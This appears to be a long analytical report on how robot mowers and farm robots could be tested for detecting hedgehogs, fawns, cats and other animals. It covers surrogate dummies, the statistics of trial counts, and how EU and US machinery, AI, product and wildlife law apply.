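The smallest animal is not always at the greatest risk. In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) followed up the earlier mower experiments and found that the chance of injury rose with a hedgehog's height up to about 7 centimetres and then fell. They therefore propose two dummies, one 7 centimetres tall and weighing less than 400 grams, and one at least 10 centimetres tall and weighing more than 600 grams.

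Most ready-made surrogates are much larger because they are made for testing cars. 4activeSystems' *4activeAN* (2024) lists deer, moose, wild boar and cattle. The smallest is a lying calf, one metre long and about 40 centimetres high. But the product page *Biofidelic deer dummy* advertises a fawn for testing detectors on mowers, with optional heating and imitation bone and soft tissue for radar. Both manufacturers call their products realistic, but neither supports this with measurements from live animals.

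A dummy's weight matters only if the machine has to touch it. The roe deer dummy from 4activeSystems weighs 4.5 kilograms, far less than a real deer, so that it won't damage a car. That is fine for testing a camera or radar. A dummy for testing a bumper needs the right weight and grip on the ground, because one that slides too easily will not trigger the bumper when a real animal would.

A surrogate's heating should reproduce the temperature of the animal's coat in the weather on the day of the test. A thermal camera measures the outside of the coat, which is much cooler than the body underneath, so a surrogate with a surface at 38 °C would be far too easy to detect on a cool morning. Spines and feathers probably need their own measurements.

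*Fur* affects lidar and near-infrared sensors. In *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* (2021), Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues used a child-sized dummy built for testing driver assistance in cars. Its clothes reflected 40–60% of near-infrared light, which made it easy to detect. They dressed it in black cotton that reflected less than 2%, to represent a person who is hard to detect. Dark fur would be a sensible choice for animal dummies in lidar tests for the same reason, but it might make the test easier for a sensor like Sensosafe, which looks for anything that reflects light differently from plants. No single coat is hardest for every sensor to detect, so a fair test needs at least a dark coat and one that resembles the vegetation.

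A surrogate's radar return depends on what is inside it as well as its shape. Animals consist mostly of water, which reflects radar well, but a metal frame can reflect it even better. The dummy in *Using millimeter-wave radar to evaluate the performance of dummy models* therefore has a plastic frame, and one version contains material that absorbs the echo from any metal parts.

A dummy's *posture* should be based on observations of live animals. Before proposing their dummy, Rasmussen and colleagues put live hedgehogs in front of a mower that couldn't cut them. The most common posture, seen in 43% of the observations, was upright with the snout tucked in, while other hedgehogs ran away. The proposed dummy therefore stands on its feet, facing the mower or turned to either side. They left out the fully curled position, partly because a rigid dummy can't imitate it well.

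*Movement* matters most for radar, which can detect the separate motion of the legs, and 4activeSystems sells moving legs as an option. Meltebrink and colleagues moved their child dummy at 2.3 metres per second, about the speed of a jogging adult. They tested both still and moving sensors with both a still and a moving dummy. A bolting hare is several times faster and would need a longer track. A fawn surrogate should lie still.

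### Checking the surrogate against live animals

The safest way to compare a surrogate with a live animal is to mount the robot's sensors on a stand, without wheels or blades. Researchers can record cats at home with their owners, or hares and deer in enclosures. Wild fawns are harder to reach, but rescuers already carry them out of meadows, and recording a fawn just before they pick it up would add only a few seconds. The researchers then put the surrogate in the same place, record it, and compare the two sets of recordings.

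The surrogate should match the live animal's temperatures and echoes, and several different detectors should respond to it at about the same distance as they do to the animal, in both short and tall grass. If they detect the surrogate from further away, it will make machines look safer than they are.

Checks on human dummies have gaps that checks on animal surrogates would share. Meltebrink and colleagues found that their child dummy returned a weaker radar echo than a 28-year-old man. They assumed that a child's echo would be similarly weak, but did not measure one. That assumption is probably close enough for people, but a fawn differs from an adult deer in more than size, since it lies in a different position and has a different coat.

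Dead animals are useful for testing contact with a mower. Rasmussen and colleagues compared thawed hedgehogs with frozen ones to see whether a live hedgehog's tense muscles might affect the results. They found no clear effect, which encouraged them to think a plastic dummy could work. But they had only 12 results from frozen animals, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. They also warn that a faulty dummy could lead manufacturers to change their mowers in ways that make them worse for hedgehogs.

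A surrogate can change with use. Zeits, in *Vehicle test device radar return characteristics quantifying variability and wear*, looks at how repeated crashes affect the radar echo of dummy cars. A fawn dummy needs the same check after a mower has hit it a few times or after it has spent a summer in the sun.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a machine misses a share *p* of the animals it meets. The chance that it detects all of them in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a run of *n* trials without a miss is good evidence that the true miss rate is lower than *p*. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. The number of trials it takes is

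$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This gives 299 trials for a miss rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The number of trials is roughly three divided by the miss rate.

The formula can also be used in reverse to show what a given number of perfect runs can support. ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), a test procedure from a British network for farm robots, requires at least five repeats of each trial. COVR recommends at least ten. Rasmussen and colleagues propose 60 for each size of hedgehog dummy, and they count injuries instead of misses.

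| Trials without a failure | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | Below 45% |
| 10 | Below 26% |
| 60 | Below 4.9% |
| 299 | Below 1% |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% |

ARRNet requires a robot to detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials. With five repeats, the robot must detect it every time, but one that misses three obstacles in ten would still do so 17% of the time. Five repeats can reveal a serious fault but can't establish a 95% detection rate. This is especially true for fawns, because the smallest obstacle in the procedure is a cardboard box at least 40 centimetres across.

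Rasmussen and colleagues chose their number of trials by simulating results for different mowers, and found that precision improved much less after about 50 trials. However, they had to leave out four of the 19 mowers because those models caused few or no injuries. Buyers would want a safety label to identify these mowers, but showing that an injury is very rare takes more trials than measuring how often a common one occurs.

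A strict test can also fail good machines. A mower that misses only one fawn in 1,000 has about a 26% chance of missing at least one in 299 trials and so failing the test. The testers could allow one miss if they increase the number of trials to 473, but they have to decide this in advance. If they plan on 299 and extend the test only when a miss occurs, the chance of passing a machine with a 1% miss rate rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

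The number of trials grows quickly when each set of conditions must be tested separately. Suppose the testers want evidence of a miss rate below 1% for each combination of three species, two sizes and two light levels. Those 12 combinations would require 12 × 299 = 3,588 trials. At five minutes each, the trials would take 299 hours, whereas AgrifoodTEF allows three to five days for an ARPA test. The mower that misses one fawn in 1,000 would have less than a 3% chance of completing all the trials without a miss.

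The testers could instead spread 299 trials evenly over the 12 combinations. That would support the claim that the average miss rate is below 1%, but the rate for one combination, such as young hares at night, could still be as high as 12%. A reasonable compromise is to run the full 299 trials on the combination that looks hardest and fewer on the rest.

### Why repeated passes count for less

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the next. Driving past the same dummy in the same spot 299 times does not meet this condition, because a sensor that gets a clear view of the dummy the first time will probably get one every time. The testers learn little after the first few passes.

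A standard approximation for the number of independent trials that *n* passes are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of passes in each set-up and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the testers make ten passes in each of 30 set-ups, and *ρ* is 0.5. The 300 passes are then worth about 55 independent trials, which support a miss rate below about 5%, not 1%.

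Automatic measurements can exaggerate the amount of evidence even more. The outdoor test stand of Meltebrink and colleagues records every six milliseconds whether a sensor detects the dummy, so a three-metre crossing at 2.3 metres per second produces more than 200 measurements. These are useful for mapping where the sensor works, which is the stand's purpose, but they all come from one encounter.

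The remedy is to vary the patch of grass, the position and posture of the surrogate, and the time of day between passes, and ideally to use a different copy of the surrogate too. The same test stand starts a run every three hours, day and night, and whenever there is rain or fog, so it captures a good range of weather. But it stays in one place, and Barrelmeyer and colleagues point out that fixed sites can't reproduce the dust, vibration and variety of fields and crops that a machine meets at work. They built portable lidar stations that can track a robot in an ordinary field.

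### What simulation can add

A simulator can run a million encounters without anyone moving a dummy. It can vary the height of the grass, the angle of the sun and the position of the fawn far more widely than a test site can. But the miss rate it produces is for simulated fawns, and if the software makes every fawn slightly too warm, all million runs will contain the same error.

Simulation is most useful for finding the conditions in which a machine does worst, so that testers can concentrate their physical trials there. They can check the simulator by using it to predict the results of those trials before running them. If it predicts that a mower will detect a leveret in dense clover and the mower doesn't, the simulator's results for clover are unreliable.

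Sensor recordings from earlier trials also help with software updates. COVR states that any change to a robot's program requires a new validation, but repeating 3,588 trials for every monthly update would be impractical. Engineers can instead run the new software on the recordings and check whether it misses anything the old version detected. This works well for detection but less well for steering, because a robot that turned earlier would have recorded different data from then on.

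### Testing with animals the maker has not seen

However many trials a machine passes with surrogates for fawns, hares and cats, the statistics apply only to those surrogates in the conditions tested. A detector that had learned to look for warm fur could detect all three every time and still miss a tortoise. Adding a tortoise surrogate would still leave other animals, such as the grass snake, untested.

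A better test would include held-out species, which the manufacturer has not seen and can't prepare for. An independent laboratory could run it as follows:

1. It builds surrogates of many species that differ in size, coat, temperature and posture, and checks them against live animals.
2. It publishes the range of sizes and temperatures, but not the list of species.
3. The manufacturer submits a machine with its software and sensitivity settings fixed.
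4. The laboratory draws some of the species at random and mixes trials of them with trials of familiar animals and with empty runs.
5. It publishes the miss rates for familiar and held-out species separately, along with the rate of false stops.

The empty runs keep a machine from passing just by stopping for everything. They should include molehills, warm stones, clumps of clover and all the test equipment. In the hedgehog experiments of Rasmussen and colleagues, one mower turned away before touching the animal but did not when they repeated the test. They suspect it had detected something larger in the background, such as their camera.

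If a machine detects 99% of familiar surrogates but only 70% of held-out ones, it has probably learned to recognise particular animals and needs a more general method, such as open-set recognition. If the two rates are similar, there is some reason to trust it with untested species.

The strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of species tested. The formula for trials also applies to species drawn at random from a large collection. If five species all pass, as many as 45% of the collection could still fail. To support a claim that fewer than 10% would fail, 29 species must all pass. The laboratory could limit the work by running ten trials with each species, or 290 in all. Ten trials would almost certainly expose a species that the machine misses half the time, but would have only about a 65% chance of exposing one that it misses 10% of the time.

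The test would get weaker with use, because a manufacturer that fails learns something about which surrogates are in the collection. The laboratory would have to keep replacing the surrogates and vary their materials, or a detector could learn to recognise heating pads and synthetic fur instead of animals. It may also be impossible to confirm that a species is new to a detector, since many detectors start from general image software trained on huge numbers of photographs. Those photographs quite possibly include real polecats, even if the detector has never been shown the laboratory's model of one.

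A laboratory will build the surrogates that somebody thought of and that are practical to make, so its collection will not be a random sample of the animals in a meadow. It will probably have many models of warm mammals and very few of frogs.

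## What law and certification require

No law obliges a manufacturer to test its robots on unfamiliar species, but European law will soon require some robots to detect certain animals. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 Directive. The old Directive already made European Union countries responsible for the safety of domestic animals "where appropriate". The new Regulation adds a specific duty for machines that work without an operator. Shops can still sell machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old rules, so mowers designed without this duty in mind will remain in circulation for some time.

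### The duty to detect domestic animals

The duty applies to autonomous mobile machinery, the EU's term for mobile machines that perform their safety functions without constant interaction with an operator. On a plain reading, this includes robot mowers. Section 3.3.3 of Annex III gives the manufacturer two ways to comply, and requires both if the risk assessment shows that both are necessary:

- The machine works in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around its edge.
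- The machine carries sensors meant to pick up "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle" nearby.

An enclosure protects only the animals it keeps out, and a stock fence that stops a cow won't stop a cat. A buried boundary wire confines the mower but doesn't block animals, so it hardly counts as an enclosure. Most robot mowers will therefore have to rely on detecting animals.

Under the second option, an obstacle matters only where it could endanger people, domestic animals or the machine's safe operation. A boulder that could tip a robot over counts, but a dandelion doesn't. It would make little sense for this condition to name domestic animals and then leave out those the machine might run over, although a very literal reading would exclude a cat in front of a mower because the cat is in danger rather than causing it.

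The Regulation does not define domestic animals, though in recital 5 the European Union states that they include farm animals.

| Animal | Domestic? | Could it endanger people, domestic animals or the machine? | Must the machine detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Yes, as a farm animal | Yes, because of its size | Yes |
| Cat | Yes | Only itself | Yes |
| Wild hedgehog | No | Hardly | Probably not |
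| Roe deer fawn | No | Possibly, by contaminating feed | Probably not, but arguable |

A manufacturer can therefore probably comply with section 3.3.3 while ignoring hedgehogs. Feral cats are harder to classify because they belong to a domestic species but live wild. This matters little in practice, since no sensor could distinguish a feral cat from a pet.

A fawn is arguably an obstacle that could endanger domestic animals, because its carcass in the hay creates a risk of botulism. A manufacturer would reply that the danger comes from the feed, weeks later, and not from an obstacle near the machine. That is probably right, but no court has yet had a chance to consider the question. The argument is simpler for adult deer and wild boar, because hitting one could damage or overturn a small field robot.

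Even for cats, the duty is vague, because it sets no maximum miss rate or minimum distance. If touching a cat with a bumper counts as detecting something in the machine's vicinity, many mowers already on sale may comply; otherwise, their manufacturers need new sensors. The stricter reading fits the purpose better, since a bumper detects a cat only when the mower hits it.

The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the Regulation. The guide's part on autonomous mobile machines was still unfinished in autumn 2026, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* by IBF Solutions, a company that sells machine-safety software. The Commission had asked standards bodies to deliver standards for these machines by January 2026.

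Where the state of the art makes an objective in Annex III impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as it can. As heat cameras become more common on mowers, manufacturers will find it harder to argue that a bumper is the best they can do.

Section 3.3.3 also covers machines that pull trailers or towed equipment. Their movements must not create risks for people, domestic animals or "any other obstacle" in the danger zone, and this time the wording has no qualifier. Taken literally, a driverless machine towing a mower must not endanger a fawn or even a mound of earth. Courts will presumably read the requirement more narrowly.

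### Where only people count

Several other provisions of the Regulation do not cover animals. It defines a danger zone as a place where a person is at risk. Before starting a machine, the operator must be able to make sure that no person is in that zone, but the rule does not mention animals that may be under the machine. When a machine drives itself to its charging station, the Regulation requires protection against collisions with "a person or other machinery". Manufacturers must also minimise psychological stress for operators, but not for animals.

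The definition of a safety component is similarly limited to separately sold parts or software whose failure would endanger people. A fawn detector sold as an add-on for mowers would therefore not usually qualify.

A type of machine listed as high-risk can face stricter checks, but most of the criteria for listing it cover only harm to people. The Commission has to consider how badly a person could be hurt, how many people the harm could affect and how long they are exposed. Its sources include databases of injuries and accidents at work. These criteria would give the Commission little reason to list a type of mower that killed a thousand cats a year but never hurt a person.

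The Regulation's provision for protecting the environment "where applicable" also does little for wild animals, because Annex III limits the environmental requirements to machines that apply pesticides and similar products.

Two provisions help domestic animals. Under Article 45, a national authority that finds a machine endangers them, even though the machine meets every requirement, must make the company remove the risk, withdraw the product or recall it. Manufacturers must also prevent operators from changing settings in ways that could create a hazard. That rule makes it hard to justify a button that switches off cat avoidance, though it probably allows a button that switches off avoidance of wild hedgehogs.

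### Vacuum cleaners, tractors and delivery robots

The Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. Regulators have generally taken "household appliances" to mean machines for housekeeping, such as vacuum cleaners, and have treated electric garden tools as machinery. Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation*, a guide for importers, also lists robot mowers as machinery.

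A typical robot vacuum has Wi-Fi, so it falls under the Radio Equipment Directive. The Directive requires manufacturers to protect the health and safety of people and domestic animals, so a vacuum that tore cats' tails could well violate it. However, the Directive does not specifically require the vacuum to detect cats.

Oddly, the exclusion for household appliances seems to depend on whether the robot has Wi-Fi. The old Directive (European Union, 2019) excluded these appliances only if the low-voltage rules covered them, and those rules start at 75 volts DC, far above the voltage of a robot vacuum's battery. The new Regulation also excludes household appliances covered by the radio rules, and the European Union gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. On a literal reading, a battery-powered robot vacuum is therefore exempt if it has a radio, but otherwise it is machinery and has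 to detect cats. A regulator might avoid this result by treating the robot and its mains charger as a single appliance. A cleaning robot built for offices is machinery either way, because it is not intended for domestic use.

Farm tractors have their own approval law, Regulation 167/2013, so the Machinery Regulation excludes them. The tractor law was written with drivers in mind and has no comparable clause on detecting animals. The exclusion does not cover machinery mounted on a tractor, so a driverless tractor and the mower on its front can fall under different laws. The detection clause can then apply only to the mower, even though the tractor steers both. Small field robots are more likely to count as machinery, because the legal definition of a tractor requires a design speed of at least 6 km/h and a main function of pulling or carrying implements.

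The Machinery Regulation partly covers delivery robots. It applies to road vehicles that no specific EU law covers, except for risks that arise from travelling on public roads. It clearly covers the risk of a robot hitting a dog in a warehouse yard. Whether it covers the same collision on a pavement may depend on whether national traffic law treats the pavement as part of the road.

### How the AI Act applies now

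Many robots use AI to detect animals, but only a few articles of the EU's AI Act apply directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this change in July 2026 by moving machinery to a different list of products. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, concludes that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

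The Commission must reintroduce the Act's requirements for high-risk AI by adding equivalent ones to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date by which they must apply. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists every change to the Regulation up to late July 2026. Apart from the Omnibus, the changes corrected dates and added emergency procedures. None alters the duty to detect domestic animals.

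The new AI requirements may do little for animals. The Omnibus defines a safety component of an AI system by reference to the health and safety of "persons or property", so whether animal-detection software qualifies could depend on whether someone owns the animals. Software that detects cows might qualify because cows are property, but software meant only to protect wild hedgehogs does not.

### Who checks the machine

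Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets its legal safety requirements. For most machines, including robot mowers, the manufacturer does this itself, and no outsider has to examine the machine before it goes on sale. The manufacturer assesses the risks, designs the machine to reduce them, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The European Union justifies this on the ground that the manufacturer knows the design best, which is true, but the manufacturer also has the strongest interest in a favourable result.

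Stricter rules apply to the machines listed in Annex I. Manufacturers of Part B machines, such as chainsaws, can assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they need a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. Machines in Part A always need assessment by a notified body. Buyers can tell whether a notified body took part in the assessment, because its number then follows the CE mark.

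Part A includes safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A detector that keeps learning in the owner's garden seems to qualify. It is less clear whether this covers a neural network trained on photographs at the factory and never changed afterwards. IBF Solutions reports that the draft guidance on AI safety functions was not yet fully approved in October 2026. If fixed networks don't count, manufacturers can assess most animal detectors themselves.

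Even where a notified body is involved, it may examine very little of the machine. If a machine has a built-in learning system, the body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). The body might approve a mower's cat-detection software without checking whether its brakes work in wet grass. The same guidance excludes sales literature from the technical file. This point was made in response to a question about emission figures, but the reasoning applies equally to an advertisement that calls a mower hedgehog-friendly.

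Harmonised standards make self-assessment easier. If a product meets a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If the standard does not cover animals, the manufacturer gets no such presumption for them and has to produce its own evidence.

Standards cited under the old Directive also need a new citation under the new Regulation. The first decision under that Regulation was still to come in April 2026, and the minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, describe it as a priority. According to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, by the construction equipment trade association CECE, the Commission wanted to carry over the vast majority of existing standards. In September, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) was still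 amending the list for the old Directive.

### What standards count as harm

ISO 12100 is the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery, and more specialised standards build on it. Its 2010 edition defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and excludes risks to domestic animals, property and the environment from its scope. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the standard without considering domestic animals, even though the Regulation requires manufacturers to protect them.

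ISO 13482 covers animals more fully. The 2014 edition, on personal care robots, mainly concerned people but included domestic animals and property where appropriate. Compliance Gate lists the standard under a newer title, which covers service robots in general. If the revised edition has kept the old wording on animals, manufacturers of household robots have a good reason to include pets in their risk assessments. However, the standard has no test with a cat-sized object, and "where appropriate" leaves a lot to the manufacturer's judgment.

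The robot mower standard, IEC 60335-2-107, concentrates on protecting people's feet. It belongs to a family of household appliance standards whose general part deals with hazards to people in and around the home. Tests with its foot-shaped probes and 40-centimetre cylinder can show that a mower protects a child, and some of that protection will extend to a cat. But the tests don't measure the miss rate for cats, and none of the three standards treats fright as a harm in itself.

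### American rules

The United States has no general machinery law like the EU's. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of robot mowers and vacuum cleaners, but its statute defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, which in practice means harm to people. The federal mower standard covers only walk-behind mowers, so it does not apply to robots. Industry bodies publish a voluntary American version of the IEC standard.

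If a mower injures a dog, the dog's owner can sue. American courts generally treat pets as property, and compensation often covers little more than the animal's market value or the vet's bill. The risk of a lawsuit gives manufacturers some reason to protect dogs, but none to protect wild rabbits, which have no owners to sue them. For pets, the EU's rules are stronger as written, because they require precautions before an injury happens.

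### Wildlife law

Wildlife law protects some animals that product law leaves out, but it mostly applies to the person using the machine, and often only to deliberate harm. The EU's Habitats Directive forbids the deliberate killing of listed species, which include the sand lizard but not the common European hedgehog. The EU's highest court has held that killing can be deliberate if a person accepts the possibility of it. Someone who knows that sand lizards bask on a lawn and sends out a mower anyway may therefore risk breaking the law.

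Germany gives hedgehogs special protection and forbids people to injure or kill them. Britain has a much narrower rule, which bans certain methods of killing or trapping them. German animal welfare law also forbids killing a vertebrate without good reason, and prosecutors have used it against farmers who mowed without searching for fawns. Some German towns also restrict the hours when robot mowers may run.

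American law has similar limits. The Endangered Species Act can cover accidental killing, but only of listed species. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act protects far more birds, but in April 2025 the Interior Department returned to the view that the Act does not cover accidental deaths. On that view, a farmer whose robot accidentally mows over a nest has not violated the Act.

A warning required by product law can affect an owner's liability under wildlife law. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to tell users about risks that remain after all protective measures. If a manual warns that a robotic mower may not detect small animals at night, an owner who runs it at night can't easily claim not to have known. The warning is useful, but it also shifts some of the legal risk from the company that chose the sensors to a customer who may never have read the warning.

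### What a certificate could truthfully say

A CE mark does not certify that a machine is safe for animals. It shows that the manufacturer declares the product to meet the EU laws that require the mark. A certificate for animal safety would have to be a separate document, and it should name exactly what the laboratory tested. For example, with invented results:

> The laboratory tested Model M with software version 3.1 at factory settings. In all 299 independent night-time trials in dry grass up to 8 cm high, the mower stopped its blades before touching a heated dummy of an adult hedgehog. This supports a miss rate below 1% for this dummy in these conditions, with 95% confidence. In 40 hours of mowing without a dummy, the mower made two false stops. The laboratory did not test young hedgehogs, other species, wet grass or whether the mower frightens animals.

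The shorter wording "hedgehog-safe" claims far more, because it implies that the result applies to live hedgehogs, including juveniles, in any weather and after any software update. The version number matters because an update could change the miss rate. Under the Machinery Regulation, an update that the manufacturer planned does not count as a substantial modification, so the law would not necessarily require a new assessment. The certificate should therefore lapse when the detection software changes, unless the laboratory has checked the new version.

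Few buyers will read a full paragraph in a shop, so a label could show the species, the miss rate and the rate of false stops, with a link to the full text. Since September 2026, EU consumer law has banned sustainability labels that are not backed by a public authority or an independently monitored certification scheme. The law includes animal welfare among the characteristics these labels can describe, so a manufacturer probably can't use its own hedgehog label without such backing.

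### A mandatory test or a voluntary label

A voluntary label is quicker to introduce because it needs no new legislation, and a laboratory can improve the test each year without waiting for governments to agree. Manufacturers that don't want the label pay nothing, which matters in an industry where about 98% of companies are small or medium-sized, according to the European Union.

The label's weakness, like LADYBIRD's, is that the animal's safety depends on what buyers choose. Suppose half the mowers in a district have the label and a hedgehog meets five different mowers. The chance that all five are labelled is about 3%. On average, though, 2.5 of the five would be unlabelled, so the label could still halve the danger if labelled mowers were harmless. It is unclear whether half of all buyers would pay extra for a labelled mower.

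A mandatory test would cover every new mower, but a test for wild animals would first need a legal basis. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk machines by itself, and it must add the AI requirements, but it has no general power to add wild animals to section 3.3.3. Adding them would take new legislation, which the Commission could propose with its review of the Regulation, due by July 2028. Standards bodies could add a hedgehog test to the mower standard sooner, but manufacturers could skip it because the law does not require what the test would measure.

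A country would also have difficulty acting alone. The Regulation stops member states from blocking compliant machines for reasons relating to the matters it covers. A government could argue that the Regulation does not cover wild hedgehogs, and that the EU treaties allow trade restrictions to protect the health and life of animals. It would still have to show that its rule was proportionate, and manufacturers would probably challenge the rule. Restricting the use of mowers is legally easier than restricting their sale.

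The case for a mandatory test is strongest for the blades and housing. Some mowers in the collision experiments consistently did no damage to hedgehogs, so a legal limit on injuries would require other manufacturers to match designs that already exist. The case is weaker for detection, because regulators do not yet know what miss rate is achievable at a tolerable rate of false stops. If they set a limit now, it could be strict enough to force good mowers off the market or lenient enough to give poor ones official approval. In the meantime, a label showing both rates would help buyers and give regulators the figures they need to set a limit.
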